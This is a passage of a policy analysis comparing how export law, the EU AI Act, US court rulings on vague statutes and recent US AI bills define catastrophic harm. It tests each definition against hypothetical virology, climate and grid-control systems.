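The general purpose criterion is harder to copy because it depends on intent, and the virology company does intend to make vaccines. The phrase about types and quantities is more useful because it checks a stated purpose against something visible. A company that says it wants a vaccine for one strain of influenza, but trains its model to make forty pathogens more transmissible, has a capability out of proportion to its stated purpose.

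Kelle also warns that officials without chemical training may be unable to tell whether a molecule belongs to a scheduled family. Officials would have the same trouble with an AI list entry that only a specialist could apply.

### Catch-all controls on exports

Export law uses a catch-all clause differently, by letting the government tell a particular company that the clause applies. The EU's 2021 regulation on dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses, has a long annex of items that need an export licence. It also requires a licence for unlisted items if the authorities inform the exporter that a buyer may intend them for chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, or for missiles that can carry such weapons. An exporter who knows of such a plan must report it, and the authorities then decide whether to require a licence.

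American export rules have similar controls. Under them, a seller knows something if it is aware that it is highly probable, and officials can infer that awareness if the seller deliberately avoids the facts. A manufacturer of ordinary pumps can therefore sell to dairies without legal advice, but it can't ignore signs that a customer is making nerve agents.

The notice is the most useful part for an AI carve-out. If the regulator decides that a climate planner meets the harm test, it writes to the developer, who then knows that the safe harbour no longer applies. Nobody has to guess what "catastrophic potential" means, and developers of weather apps who have received no letter can carry on working.

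The regulator can give notice only to AI developers it knows about. Export controls depend on a buyer, whose name and business officials can investigate, but a developer who publishes a virology model's weights has no particular buyer. The AI version should therefore depend on what the system can do and how its developer distributes it, with the customer as one piece of evidence.

### Exemptions in the AI Act

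The EU's AI Act uses the list with an exemption. Annex III names the high-risk uses, and Article 6(3) releases a listed system that poses no significant risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. The law firm Cuatrecasas summarises the four conditions, any one of which is enough. The system may:

- perform a narrow procedural task
- improve the result of work that a person has already completed
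- detect patterns in decisions without replacing human assessment
- carry out a preparatory task for an assessment

The exemption never covers a system that profiles people. The provider of any other listed system judges for itself whether a condition applies, documents its reasoning and registers the system.

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) would keep the exemption narrow. According to LexBlog, a provider could not qualify for it just by adding a requirement for human involvement. Modulos, a compliance company, reports that the draft also calls Annex III "an exhaustive list". Guidance can therefore widen or narrow the exemption, but it can't add a use that legislators left off the list.

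These four conditions would work badly as an exemption for catastrophic hazards. They measure how much a system influences someone's decision, which makes sense for software that ranks job applicants. But a virology model that suggests mutations for a scientist to test arguably does only preparatory work, even though the suggestion itself is dangerous. An exemption for catastrophic hazards should instead depend on the harm test, and it should take effect only after the regulator accepts the evidence, because Article 6(3) lets a provider who makes an honest mistake about whether its system qualifies put that system on the market.

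The rule about profiling is worth borrowing. A drafter could always deny the exemption to systems that can make a listed pathogen more transmissible, but keep it available for borderline cases such as the hospital program that predicts which antibiotics will fail.

The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the July amendment to the AI Act, adds a ban that combines named outputs with a general test of foreseeability and care. From 2 December 2026, it prohibits AI systems that make sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. A developer breaks the ban by supplying a system for that purpose. A developer with another purpose breaks it only if the system lacks reasonable safeguards and makes such material as a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" without significant technical modification. California's definition of catastrophic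 risk likewise requires both a severe harm and a listed kind of cause.

The combination makes sense for image generators, because nearly all of them could produce a banned picture if somebody tried hard enough, and a ban on the capability alone would cover the whole industry. It is riskier for pathogens. A virology model might have good safeguards that a thief could remove with an afternoon of retraining. A court would then have to decide whether that retraining was a "significant technical modification", and if it was, the law would never have covered the model.

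### Four named risks and a duty to look for others

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI names four risks and leaves the developer to identify any others. A company that signs the code's safety chapter must always assess the four named risks. It must also draw up a wider list of possible dangers to health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society, using what it knows about its own model, similar models and past incidents. It then decides which of these are systemic and assesses those too.

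Either route can bring a risk into the assessment, but a company has more discretion over risks that aren't on the list. Every signatory must assess cyber offence, which is listed, even if it thinks the danger is exaggerated. A fifth risk is added only if the company decides that it belongs. The company must then find or invent tests for it, set a level at which it becomes unacceptable and explain all this to the regulator, an expense that competitors avoid if they look less carefully for risks.

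The Commission has to publish its assessment of whether codes of practice are adequate, which gives it a chance to notice if signatories never find new risks. A regulator could do more by publishing the extra risks that each company considered and rejected, so that competitors and outside scientists could see what the company had missed.

The code applies to general-purpose models, but a carve-out could place a similar duty on developers of narrow systems. The climate planner's developer can judge better than any official how a bad plan might affect rainfall. A small company's search should probably be short, with perhaps two pages written on the worst plausible misuse and the worst plausible error.

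### General words after a list of crimes

American courts have twice shown how general words after a list can fail, both times in cases about the same sentence of a criminal law. Federal law forbids convicted felons to possess guns, and the Armed Career Criminal Act sets a minimum sentence of 15 years for those who do so after three convictions for violent felonies or serious drug offences. Its definition of a violent felony named burglary, arson, extortion and crimes involving explosives, then added any crime that "otherwise involves conduct that presents a serious potential risk of physical injury to another". Lawyers call these last words the residual clause.

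Larry Begay had a dozen drunk-driving convictions in New Mexico, where the fourth and later offences are felonies. After he admitted possessing a gun illegally, a judge treated those felonies as violent and applied the 15-year minimum. In *Begay v. United States* (2008), the U.S. Supreme Court held that the clause didn't cover drunk driving, though it accepted that drunk driving was extremely dangerous and noted that alcohol-related crashes had killed more than 17,000 people in 2006.

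Justice Stephen Breyer reasoned that Congress would not have needed examples if it had wanted to cover every dangerous crime. He concluded that the examples limited the general words to crimes similar to them "in kind as well as in degree of risk posed". Burglary and arson typically involve purposeful, violent and aggressive conduct, unlike drunk driving. The government argued that the word "otherwise" made the clause independent of the list, but Breyer answered that the word could refer to a similar risk produced in a different way.

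A court could use the same reasoning to defeat a carve-out that names biological weapons and cyberattacks, then adds systems that "otherwise present a serious risk of mass death". It could agree that a faulty grid controller might kill thousands and still exclude it from the carve-out, as the court in *Edwards* did with the toilet bowl.

The *Begay* test didn't last. In *Sykes v. United States* (2011), the U.S. Supreme Court majority counted fleeing from police in a car as a violent felony and held that a crime's level of risk generally determines whether it qualifies.

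The next defendant, Samuel Johnson, had an earlier conviction for possessing a short-barrelled shotgun. The government treated it as a violent felony, and he received 15 years. In *Johnson v. United States* (2015), a majority of the U.S. Supreme Court stopped trying to interpret the residual clause and struck it down as too vague.

Justice Antonin Scalia's opinion identifies two uncertainties. One was how to estimate the risk. Earlier rulings required a judge to ignore what the defendant had done and imagine the "ordinary case" of the crime, but judges had no reliable way to decide what that was. In an attempted burglary, for example, a homeowner might chase the burglar and start a fight, or might shout from a window while the burglar ran away.

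The other uncertainty was how much risk was enough. The list made this harder to decide, because judges had to measure "serious potential risk" against four crimes that differed widely. A burglar may enter an occupied house at night or an empty one at noon, and an extortionist may threaten a beating or send an embarrassing letter. Scalia compared the clause to a list of fire-engine red, light pink, maroon, navy blue and other colours that involve shades of red, which is less clear than "shades of red" alone.

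Scalia accepted that each uncertainty might have been tolerable by itself, but together they left judges guessing about sentences of 15 years to life. He also had evidence that the guessing would continue, because the Court had already decided four cases on the clause using different tests, and lower courts disagreed about what they were supposed to measure.

Justice Samuel Alito, dissenting, would have upheld the clause by applying it to what each defendant had actually done. The majority rejected that approach, partly because the Act counts past convictions, and a court can't easily reconstruct the facts behind an old guilty plea. Two other justices agreed that Johnson should win but thought the Court could reach that result by interpreting the clause, without striking it down.

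*Johnson* does not make every general risk standard unconstitutional. Dozens of criminal laws use phrases such as "substantial risk", and the majority generally did not doubt that these laws are constitutional when they apply to real conduct on a particular occasion. The decision also left the four named crimes in force.

The list may not have been the main defect. In *Sessions v. Dimaya* (2018), the U.S. Supreme Court struck down a similar clause that had no list of examples, because it combined an imagined ordinary case with an undefined level of risk. Deleting the examples is therefore not enough to cure vagueness. *Dimaya* was a deportation case, so drafters also can't assume that courts will tolerate vagueness outside criminal trials.

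### Drafting around the defect

The best protection is to apply the harm test to the particular system, which specialists can test directly. Judging whether virology models ordinarily present a serious risk would repeat the mistake in *Johnson*, because an assessor would have to imagine a typical one. The harm test can still disregard a model's safeguards, since specialists can switch them off and see what the model does.

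The sample standard's phrase "anyone likely to obtain it" is more troublesome, because one assessor may imagine a student with a borrowed laboratory and another a government weapons programme. The regulator should publish a description of the attacker that testers must assume, including training, budget and equipment.

Stating a number of deaths and an increase in probability deals with the other uncertainty, at least on paper. The two assessors who differed a hundredfold over the virology model would still disagree about whether it met the limit, but they would both know what the limit was.

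A drafter can avoid the limiting interpretation in *Begay* by putting the list and the general standard in separate paragraphs and stating that the standard applies to systems unlike those on the list. In *Begay*, the word "otherwise" didn't persuade Justice Breyer that the standard covered crimes unlike the listed ones. Separate paragraphs also make it easier for a court to strike down the standard and keep the list.

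Criminal penalties need the most care. The rules could reserve them for people who knowingly build a listed system without approval or ignore a written notice. A developer who merely misjudged the general standard would lose the safe harbour but would not face prison.

The following draft combines these precautions. "Harm test" means the sample standard with its repairs and a published description of the attacker.

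*1. A system loses the safe harbour if it matches an entry in the schedule, unless the regulator has accepted independently verified evidence that the system does not meet the harm test.*

*2. A system also loses the safe harbour when the regulator notifies its developer in writing, with reasons, that the particular system meets the harm test. This paragraph applies whether or not the system resembles an entry in the schedule.*

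*3. If a court holds paragraph 2 invalid, paragraph 1 remains in force.*

Paragraph 1 covers the virology model and the vulnerability finder, and neither developer is likely to prove that its system is safe enough to be exempted. It also covers the grid controller until somebody settles the dispute about the relays. An operator with good engineers might settle it in a few months, and the answer would be useful anyway.

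The climate planner's treatment depends entirely on paragraph 2. Its developer keeps the safe harbour until the letter arrives, even if everyone at the company privately thinks the system is dangerous. The drafter could require developers to report such a belief, as exporters must report a suspicious buyer they know about. But that duty would give companies a reason not to investigate, unless the law also required the two-page search for the worst misuse and the worst error.

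## The definitions used in American AI laws and bills

American legislators have written several definitions of catastrophic harm that a drafter could copy. They wrote nearly all of them for large general-purpose models, so the drafter has to check whether the text covers narrow systems. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of state bills with foreign rules by the think tank CSIS, notes that disagreements over definitions and scope, which may seem small, have been significant obstacles to legislation.

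### The 2023 executive order

President Joe Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI required companies to report training runs and safety tests to the government once a model passed a computing threshold. The threshold was 10²³ operations for models trained primarily on biological sequence data, such as genomes, and 10²⁶ for other models.

If a chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second and rents for $2 an hour, a run at the general threshold of 10²⁶ operations costs about $140 million. A run at the biological threshold of 10²³ costs about $140,000, which a university laboratory could afford. ESM3, a protein model that EvolutionaryScale released in 2024, took about 10²⁴ operations to train, ten times the biological threshold and a hundredth of the general one.

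The biological threshold was easy to check but crude. It treated models trained on wheat genomes the same as models trained on viral ones, and it missed models trained with less computation. At the same prices, a company could spend 70,000 dollars training a virology model with 5 × 10²² operations and not have to report it.

The order also defined a "dual-use foundation model" by its capabilities. The model had to perform well at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy, or public health or safety, "such as by" making it much easier for non-experts to build weapons of mass destruction, enabling powerful cyberattacks, or evading human control through deception. The words "such as" made the list illustrative. Adding safeguards did not exempt a model from the definition.

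The threshold fit poorly with the definition of a dual-use foundation model, which also required broad training data, tens of billions of parameters and uses in many contexts. The expert virology model lacks at least the first and last of these. The thresholds applied to "any model", but they served a reporting duty for companies developing dual-use foundation models. A virology company could have argued that the biological threshold did not cover a purely biological model. That reading would have made the threshold nearly pointless. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Anyone who copies its threshold should state that it applies to narrow models.

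### SB 1047 and comparable harms

California's legislature passed SB 1047 in August 2024. The bill would have forbidden developers to release a covered model that posed an unreasonable risk of causing or materially enabling "critical harm". To be covered, a new model had to take more than 10²⁶ operations and cost more than 100 million dollars to train. The bill named three critical harms:

- a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon that causes mass casualties
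- cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that cause mass casualties or at least 500 million dollars of damage
- the same toll from a model that acts with limited human oversight and does something that would be a crime of intent, recklessness or gross negligence if a person did it

The bill then added "other grave harms to public safety and security that are of comparable severity". This is a catalog in Parchomovsky and Stein's sense, but unlike most catalogs, it required the other harms to match the named ones in severity. A court would therefore have had less excuse to require that they also resemble weapons or crimes, as Justice Breyer required in *Begay*. However, the bill needed a clearer reference point for severity, because it never defined "mass casualties" and its only figure was the 500 million dollars.

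Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024. One of his objections was that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller, specialised models might prove "equally or even more dangerous". The virology model is a good example of the smaller models he described.

### SB 53 and the laws that resemble it

A year later Newsom signed SB 53, which has the same threshold of 10²⁶ operations. Developers must publish information about their models and report serious incidents, and the largest must also publish a safety framework, but the law gives no official the power to block a release. Carnegie Endowment (2025) describes it as a transparency law that fills a gap left by Congress. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* interprets its strategy as collecting evidence on which later regulation can build.

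SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than a billion dollars in property damage. The harm must arise from a single incident in which the model does one of three things:

1. gives expert-level assistance in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
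2. carries out a cyberattack, or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight
3. evades the control of its developer or user

Unlike SB 1047, the new law states a number of deaths and omits the clause on other grave harms. Its only standard for probability is the word "material". The two assessors who put the yearly chance of an attack using the virology model at 1 in 10,000 and 1 in a million could therefore disagree about whether the risk is material, and the definition wouldn't settle it.

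The second route doesn't cover a criminal who asks a model to write an attack on a hospital network and then launches it personally, because a human is directing the conduct. The expert-assistance route doesn't cover this case either, because it doesn't mention cyber weapons. A gang could therefore use a vulnerability finder this way without bringing the finder under the definition.

The words "single incident" can also exclude damage spread across several attacks. Suppose attackers use one tool in separate raids on 30 companies, and each raid costs 40 million dollars. The total is 1.2 billion dollars, but no raid comes near the threshold, so the damage would count only if a court treated the whole campaign as one incident. SB 1047 avoided this problem for attacks on infrastructure by counting damage from a "series of cyberattacks".

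New York's legislature began with a stricter text. The RAISE Act, as it passed in June 2025, covered 100 or more deaths or serious injuries, or a billion dollars in damage, caused by either weapons of mass destruction or a model's unsupervised conduct that would be a crime. It barred developers from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of such harm. It also addressed misuse explicitly. If another person inflicted the harm, the developer was responsible only if its own activities were a substantial factor, the person's conduct was reasonably foreseeable, and the developer could reasonably have prevented it. That wording would help with the virology model, which is dangerous mostly because of what other people could do with it. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025, after agreeing with legislators on amendments that brought it much closer to California's law.

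Illinois followed in 2026 with SB 315. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* compares the state measures with the Great American AI Act, a discussion draft that two members of Congress published in June 2026. The draft closely tracked the framework of the three state measures but left out their requirement of a single incident, so the 30 raids would have counted together under its wording.

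### The FRONTIER Act of July 2026

The sponsors of that draft, Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan, turned its core into a bill within seven weeks, according to the LessWrong post *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) records that the bill was introduced on 23 July and referred to two House committees.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) restores the single-incident requirement and otherwise follows California's definition closely, but it changes the first route in two ways. It adds cyber weapons to the chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons already listed, so the hazard definition now covers the gang with the vulnerability finder. It also replaces "expert-level assistance" with "assistance that is not publicly available".

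This second change creates a problem with the baseline. One of the bill's exclusions covers information that is publicly accessible "from a source other than a foundation model", so a developer can't use it by pointing to a rival's chatbot. The weapons route doesn't contain that phrase. If a rival has released a free model that gives the same help with a pathogen, a developer can argue that its own model's assistance is "publicly available" and that the route never applied, an argument that California's wording doesn't allow.

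Unlike SB 53, the July bill lets the commerce secretary suspend or restrict a model's development, deployment or internal use on finding an "imminent catastrophic risk". The bill defines this as a "present or impending catastrophic risk". Since a catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk of harm, any model that poses one today arguably presents a "present" risk, even if the harm is years away. A judge might well read "imminent" more narrowly, but a drafter who wants to limit emergency powers to harm that is close in time should require the harm, rather than the risk, to be imminent.

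The bill's private auditors instead judge whether the largest developers have reduced risk enough for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk. A model with a hypothetical $20 billion in expected benefits and $1 billion in expected catastrophic losses would pass this test, but the secretary could still find an imminent catastrophic risk because the definition of that risk doesn't count benefits. Policy Gradients' *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress's Best* explains that somewhat smaller developers would need an audit only of whether they comply with their chosen safety framework.

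Andrew Freedman of Fathom, an organisation that favours independent verification, supported the bill in a statement carried by Capitol Releases. He argued that writing perfect rules and "freezing them in place won't work" because AI moves faster than law. That argument also applies to the bill's own definition. Officials would write the rules for auditors and safety frameworks, but the statute fixes the three routes, and adding a fourth would require another act of Congress.

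### Anthropic's draft

In October 2026 Politico published a confidential draft bill that the AI company Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. The draft uses the familiar thresholds of about 50 deaths or serious injuries, or a billion dollars in damage. According to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026), the danger must come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls. Under the draft, an independent evaluator who finds such a risk must report it to the Commerce Department within 72 hours of finishing the assessment.

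TechSpot joked that $999 million of damage and 49 deaths apparently wouldn't be a problem. The same joke could be made about any numerical threshold, and California's figures are almost the same. Most of the serious criticism was about who decides whether a model meets the definition.

Anthropic's draft and the July FRONTIER Act use nearly identical definitions, but a model could be stopped on the first day under the Act and only after a trial under the draft. The draft requires the Commerce Department to persuade a federal court before anybody can block a model. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, reports that the judge would owe no deference to the department or the evaluators. Under the FRONTIER Act, an emergency order takes effect when the secretary serves it. The developer has ten days to request a hearing, where the secretary must show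 adequate evidence, and the first order lapses after at most 45 days. Courts generally can't review the emergency order until the secretary issues a final order.

Anthropic's draft also directs the judge to consider how blocking a model would harm the developer, users and the public. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an AI safety advocacy group, objected that it doesn't mention the harm of leaving the model available. Suppose a model has a 1 in 1,000 chance each day of causing a 10 billion dollar loss, and blocking it would cost its developer and users 4 million dollars a day. Over a 30-day case, leaving the model available would cost an expected 300 million dollars, while blocking it would cost 120 million. The draft lists only the cost of blocking. A judge would be unlikely to overlook the other cost, because the government's petition would be about it, but the omission could still lead a judge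 to decide against blocking in a close case.

Other critics found the draft too rigid. It would never let the Commerce Department set standards for evaluators or decide what counts as a safe model, and it would override state laws on frontier AI. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI predicted that evaluators, who could certify themselves, would compete to offer the cheapest and least troublesome audits. Nat Purser of the auditing institute AVERI argued that if Congress overrides state safety laws, it should at least create a federal regime that can evolve.

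An Anthropic spokesperson defended the draft as a set of "sensible policies" that the company had advocated since June. Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, later conceded that the language overriding state law was "not precise enough" and promised to revise it. He suggested that later proposals would address some of the other complaints. Hashim is very critical of the draft but says it has good provisions on security, containment failures and automated AI research.

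A better defence of the court requirement than the company's is that officials could use a vague emergency power against a company they dislike, and a judge would make them produce evidence first. Hashim thinks fear of such abuse explains the draft, since the executive branch had already targeted Anthropic. A drafter could address this fear with an emergency order that takes effect at once but lapses unless a court confirms it within, say, ten days.

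### Three ways to justify blocking a model

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three serious frontier AI bills that Congress had before it by early December 2026. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws. They differ in what has to happen before a model is off the market.

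The FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive and sets no binding federal safety standards. Under the July text, which Trahan has since revised, a model may go ahead unless the secretary finds an imminent catastrophic risk, so the outcome depends on how that phrase is worded.

Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, which he announced on 3 December in a release carried by Targeted News Service, would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. As Hashim and colleagues point out, this would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does. The government wouldn't have to prove that a model is dangerous to keep it off the market. If the evidence is inconclusive, a model stays available under the July FRONTIER Act, whereas MONITOR would keep it off the market until it is approved. The definition of harm would then serve mainly to guide the officials who decide.

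The SAFE AI Act, from Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer, combines government safety standards with a power to block releases that seem unacceptably dangerous. It also includes an emergency power, which Jacobs described in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) as authority to stop models that pose "a serious and immediate danger". This summary is broader than FRONTIER's definition, since it names no weapons and no number of deaths, but the word "immediate" would make the power hard to use against a danger that builds up over years.

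The SAFE AI Act would also allow a restriction that doesn't depend on a particular harm. CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI testing centre, could require companies to set limits on how fast their models' capabilities grow and to keep meaningful human oversight. Hashim and colleagues read this as a power to ban fully automated AI research. They consider the bill the strongest of the three, but most of its measures would take 18 months to come into effect. The emergency power would take effect almost immediately.

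### Objections from defenders of open-weight models

Defenders of open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download and run, made their fullest case against SB 1047. The computer scientist Fei-Fei Li argued in Fortune in August 2024 that the bill would hold original developers responsible for misuse they couldn't predict, and that its required "kill switch" would discourage people from building on open models that somebody might later shut down.

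By the time the bill passed, the second point was weaker because the shutdown duty covered only models that the developer still controlled, but the first point remained strong. The bill treated copies and cheaply modified versions of a covered model as its derivatives, and the original developer also had to take reasonable care that these didn't pose an unreasonable risk. The same definition of harm therefore imposes a much heavier burden on a company that publishes its weights, because it can't monitor what people do with them.

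Another objection concerns the baseline for measuring risk. In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues argued that regulators should ask how much risk an open model adds to what people can do with existing technology, including closed models and search engines. SB 53 follows this approach only in part, because its exclusion counts textbooks and websites as existing sources but not other foundation models. An open-weight developer could therefore face duties over help that a foreign rival already gives away. That seems harsh on the developer, but counting rival models would bring back the problem of a baseline that changes as competitors release new models.

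Blocking powers also work differently on open models. The July FRONTIER Act extends an emergency order to fine-tuned versions of the named model and to later models trained substantially on its outputs. But the order binds only the developer, its affiliates and successors, and people who know of the order and act in concert with them, so it doesn't bind an outsider who has already downloaded the weights and works alone. For open-weight models, the decision that matters therefore comes before release. The bill partly reflects this by naming the release of weights as an example of a change that can require a new risk assessment.

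### The clauses side by side

The table uses the July text of the FRONTIER Act. "Weapons" means chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons unless the entry is more specific.

| Text | Models covered | Size of harm | Named routes | General words | Main consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive order, 2023 (revoked 2025) | Over 10²⁶ operations, or 10²³ for mainly biological data | Serious risk to security, the economy, health or safety | Weapons; cyberattacks; evading control | Yes, "such as by" | Reports to government |
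| SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | Over 10²⁶ operations and $100 million | Mass casualties, or $500 million for two routes | Weapons; attacks on infrastructure; unsupervised crimes | Yes, harms "of comparable severity" | No release if the risk is unreasonable |
| RAISE Act as passed in June 2025 (since amended) | Over 10²⁶ operations and $100 million | 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion | Weapons; unsupervised crimes | No | No deployment if the risk is unreasonable |
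| SB 53, 2025 | General-purpose, over 10²⁶ operations | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion, in one incident | Expert help with weapons; unsupervised cyberattacks or certain crimes; evading control | No | Publication and incident reports |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | General-purpose, over 10²⁶ operations | As in SB 53 | As in SB 53, plus help with cyber weapons | No | Emergency order by the commerce secretary |
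| Anthropic's draft, October 2026 | Frontier models | About 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion | Biological weapons; cyberattacks; evading control | No | Court order |

The only two texts with general words are the one that Trump revoked and the one that Newsom vetoed.

### Applying them to the virology model

The virology company trains its model from scratch on 5 × 10²² operations, one two-thousandth of the 10²⁶ threshold. SB 53 and the July FRONTIER Act therefore exclude the model, regardless of whether it could help start a pandemic. If the company used ten times as many operations, only the 2023 order's biological threshold could have covered the model.

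Lowering the computing threshold wouldn't be enough to cover specialist models, because both texts apply only to foundation models, which must have broad training data, be designed for general output and be adaptable to a wide range of tasks. A model that only answers questions about viruses doesn't meet that definition, however large it is. In July 2025 the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) warned that a frontier model could "design the next pandemic", but a small specialist model that could do the same would not be a frontier model under the law.

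A virology model adapted from a very large general-purpose model is harder to classify. Both texts count the original training run as well as the fine-tuning, so the total may pass 10²⁶ operations. The company could argue that its product is no longer designed for general output, and a regulator could reply that the model still has its general abilities. Under SB 1047, a cheaply adapted version would have counted as a derivative, so the developer of the original model would have been responsible for it.

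If the drafter removed both obstacles and kept only the definition of harm, SB 53's weapons route would clearly cover a terrorist who gets a recipe for a more transmissible virus from the model. The 2023 order's example would be slightly less certain to cover this case, because it refers to help for non-experts, and a recipe that only trained virologists can follow might not provide that. Under the FRONTIER Act, the company could still argue that a rival's free model gives the same help.

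None of the three routes in SB 53 or the FRONTIER Act covers an accident at a vaccine laboratory. Suppose researchers use a model's advice to make a flu strain more transmissible for study, and the strain accidentally escapes. They weren't making a weapon, they supervised the work themselves, and the model did what they asked. Even if thousands of people died, the event would not count as a catastrophe under either text. SB 1047's clause on comparable harms might have covered it.

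### Applying them to the climate planner

The climate planner also fails the tests of size and generality, but removing those tests would do less to bring it within the definitions. The planner doesn't help with a weapon or escape anyone's control, and a government decides whether to follow its plan. If the rains then fail across a region, the harm comes from human decisions over several seasons, so it is neither the result of unsupervised action by the AI nor a single incident. SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act also exclude risks from lawful activity of the federal government, which could be a second reason the planner isn't covered if American agencies flew the aircraft.

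A regulator could argue that the two older texts cover crop failure and famine. A failed harvest is plausibly a "serious risk" to public health under the 2023 order, and a famine is plausibly comparable in severity to a mass-casualty attack. A court would still have to decide whether "public safety" in a California bill includes people on another continent.

The simplest way to adapt these texts would be to take SB 53's definition, replace "frontier model" with "AI system", count connected incidents together and add SB 1047's clause on comparable harms. The result would cover the virology accident and the climate planner, but also software that misreads X-rays in a hundred hospitals or a braking fault in a fleet of buses, if either killed more than 50 people. California can set the threshold as low as 50 deaths because its computing threshold already excludes almost every system. Without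 that filter, the death threshold would have to exclude many more systems, and a figure nearer 1,000 would better protect the safe harbour.

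## Deciding whether a given system is covered

A developer applying the combined draft, with its schedule and harm test, needs a yes or no answer about one system, often before the system is finished. That answer can be harder to reach than it is for the expert virology model. For example, a company might fine-tune a general protein model on the genomes of thirty coronaviruses, two of which are in the schedule, to predict which variants will escape existing vaccines.

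### From the facts to a ruling

The company first has to establish what its model can do. It can look up the training data, but it has to test whether the model can identify changes that would make a virus more transmissible. It can hold back some published mutations from the training data and count how many the model finds. This is safer than the obvious test, which is to make the changes in a live virus and see whether it spreads better. The American dual-use policies were written to control that kind of experiment.

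Next, the company compares these facts with the schedule. The sample biology entry covers a model that trained on data from a listed pathogen and is "able to identify" dangerous changes. Suppose 6 of the model's top 100 suggestions match the held-back mutations, when choosing at random would give 2. One lawyer could argue that the model meets this test because it triples the odds, and another that it doesn't because most of its suggestions are wrong. Dropping the two listed viruses might not take the model outside the entry, because the original protein model may have trained on their genomes years earlier.

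If a system matches no entry on the list, the regulator can still apply the harm test. Any doubt is then more about an estimate than about the meaning of a word, as it was for the two assessors whose estimates for the virology model differed a hundredfold. A general standard leaves some doubt about any system powerful enough to raise the question of coverage, whereas a list is unclear mainly at the edges of its entries.

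The company then checks the exemptions. Under the combined draft, it could offer evidence that the model does not meet the harm test, which would require an estimate of harm even though the list seemed to have settled the case. Exemptions with more factual conditions are easier to check. For example, the AI Act denies its exemption to systems that profile people. EDPS (2025), a survey of EU bodies' AI systems by the EU's data protection supervisor, recorded little profiling among those that might fall under Annex III.

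Whatever the company decides, it should write down which version of the model it tested, which entries it considered and why it rejected them. It should also note what would change the answer, such as adding another virus to the training data, because it will probably retrain the model within months.

A developer can also ask the regulator whether its system is covered before spending more money on it. American taxpayers can request a private letter ruling, which applies the tax law to the facts they describe. If the description was accurate, the ruling generally binds the tax authority in that taxpayer's case, but other taxpayers can't use it as precedent. An AI regulator could offer the same service and publish summaries without trade secrets, so that other developers could learn from its answers. It would need to answer by a deadline, since a ruling that takes a year is of little use to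 a ten-person firm.

The EU offers something weaker. According to the European Commission's overview page, *AI Act*, a service desk gives companies information and support. The Commission is also writing guidelines on high-risk systems, but its *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI* (2026) state that they are not binding and that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

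### How often companies can't tell

appliedAI's *AI Act* (2023), an early attempt to count the doubtful cases, classified 106 systems under drafts of the Act that were still being negotiated. appliedAI is a German initiative that promotes the use of AI in industry. It took the systems from a public library of business uses, such as marketing, purchasing and recruitment. With several partner companies, it had turned the drafts into four questions: whether the system counted as AI under the law, whether the law applied to it, whether the law banned it, and whether it was high-risk.

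| Result | Systems | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | 1 | 1% |
| High-risk | 19 | 18% |
| Low-risk | 44 | 42% |
| Unclear | 42 | 40% |

Between 18 and 58 per cent of the systems were high-risk, depending on how the unclear cases are classified. The Commission had predicted 5 to 15 per cent. The share of unclear cases varied by business function. Nine of the ten systems for human resources were clearly high-risk, and 13 of the 14 for marketing and sales were clearly low-risk, but seven of the ten for accounting and finance were unclear.

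Much of the doubt came from a few phrases. For critical infrastructure, appliedAI couldn't tell whether European or national definitions applied, or what counted as a safety component in a distributed system such as a power grid. It also couldn't tell whether a system performing a safety-critical function still counted as a safety component if a backup would prevent harm when the system failed. This last question, which resembles the dispute about the relays around the grid controller, arose under a list rather than a general standard.

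The 40 per cent figure is now out of date, and it measured how often the study's classifiers were unsure, not how often people disagree. The study did not report whether several people working separately would have reached the same answers. European institutions told appliedAI that most of the unclear cases could be low-risk. appliedAI expected companies to treat them as high-risk anyway, because a legal department takes less risk by wrongly classifying a system as high-risk than by wrongly classifying it as low-risk. If that is right, an unclear list burdens harmless systems even when its drafters never meant to include them.

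By September 2024 the appliedAI Institute's *Risk Classification Database* (2024) had grown to 641 systems, but it is of limited use for the present law. The institute warns that the analysis dates from 2023 and ignores the exemption in Article 6(3), and that most of the systems are industrial. It also warns that some cases were unclear only because the classifiers had too little information, a problem that better wording in the law would not fix.

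A later study, the appliedAI Institute's *Risky Business or Safe Bets?*, looked at companies instead of a library of examples. It tried to classify the riskiest use of AI at each of 628 German startups, using legal expertise, a language model and manual checks. It could not reach a conclusion about 69 of these uses, or 11 per cent. Of the other 559, it classified 142 as high-risk, 147 as subject only to transparency duties and 270 as low-risk.

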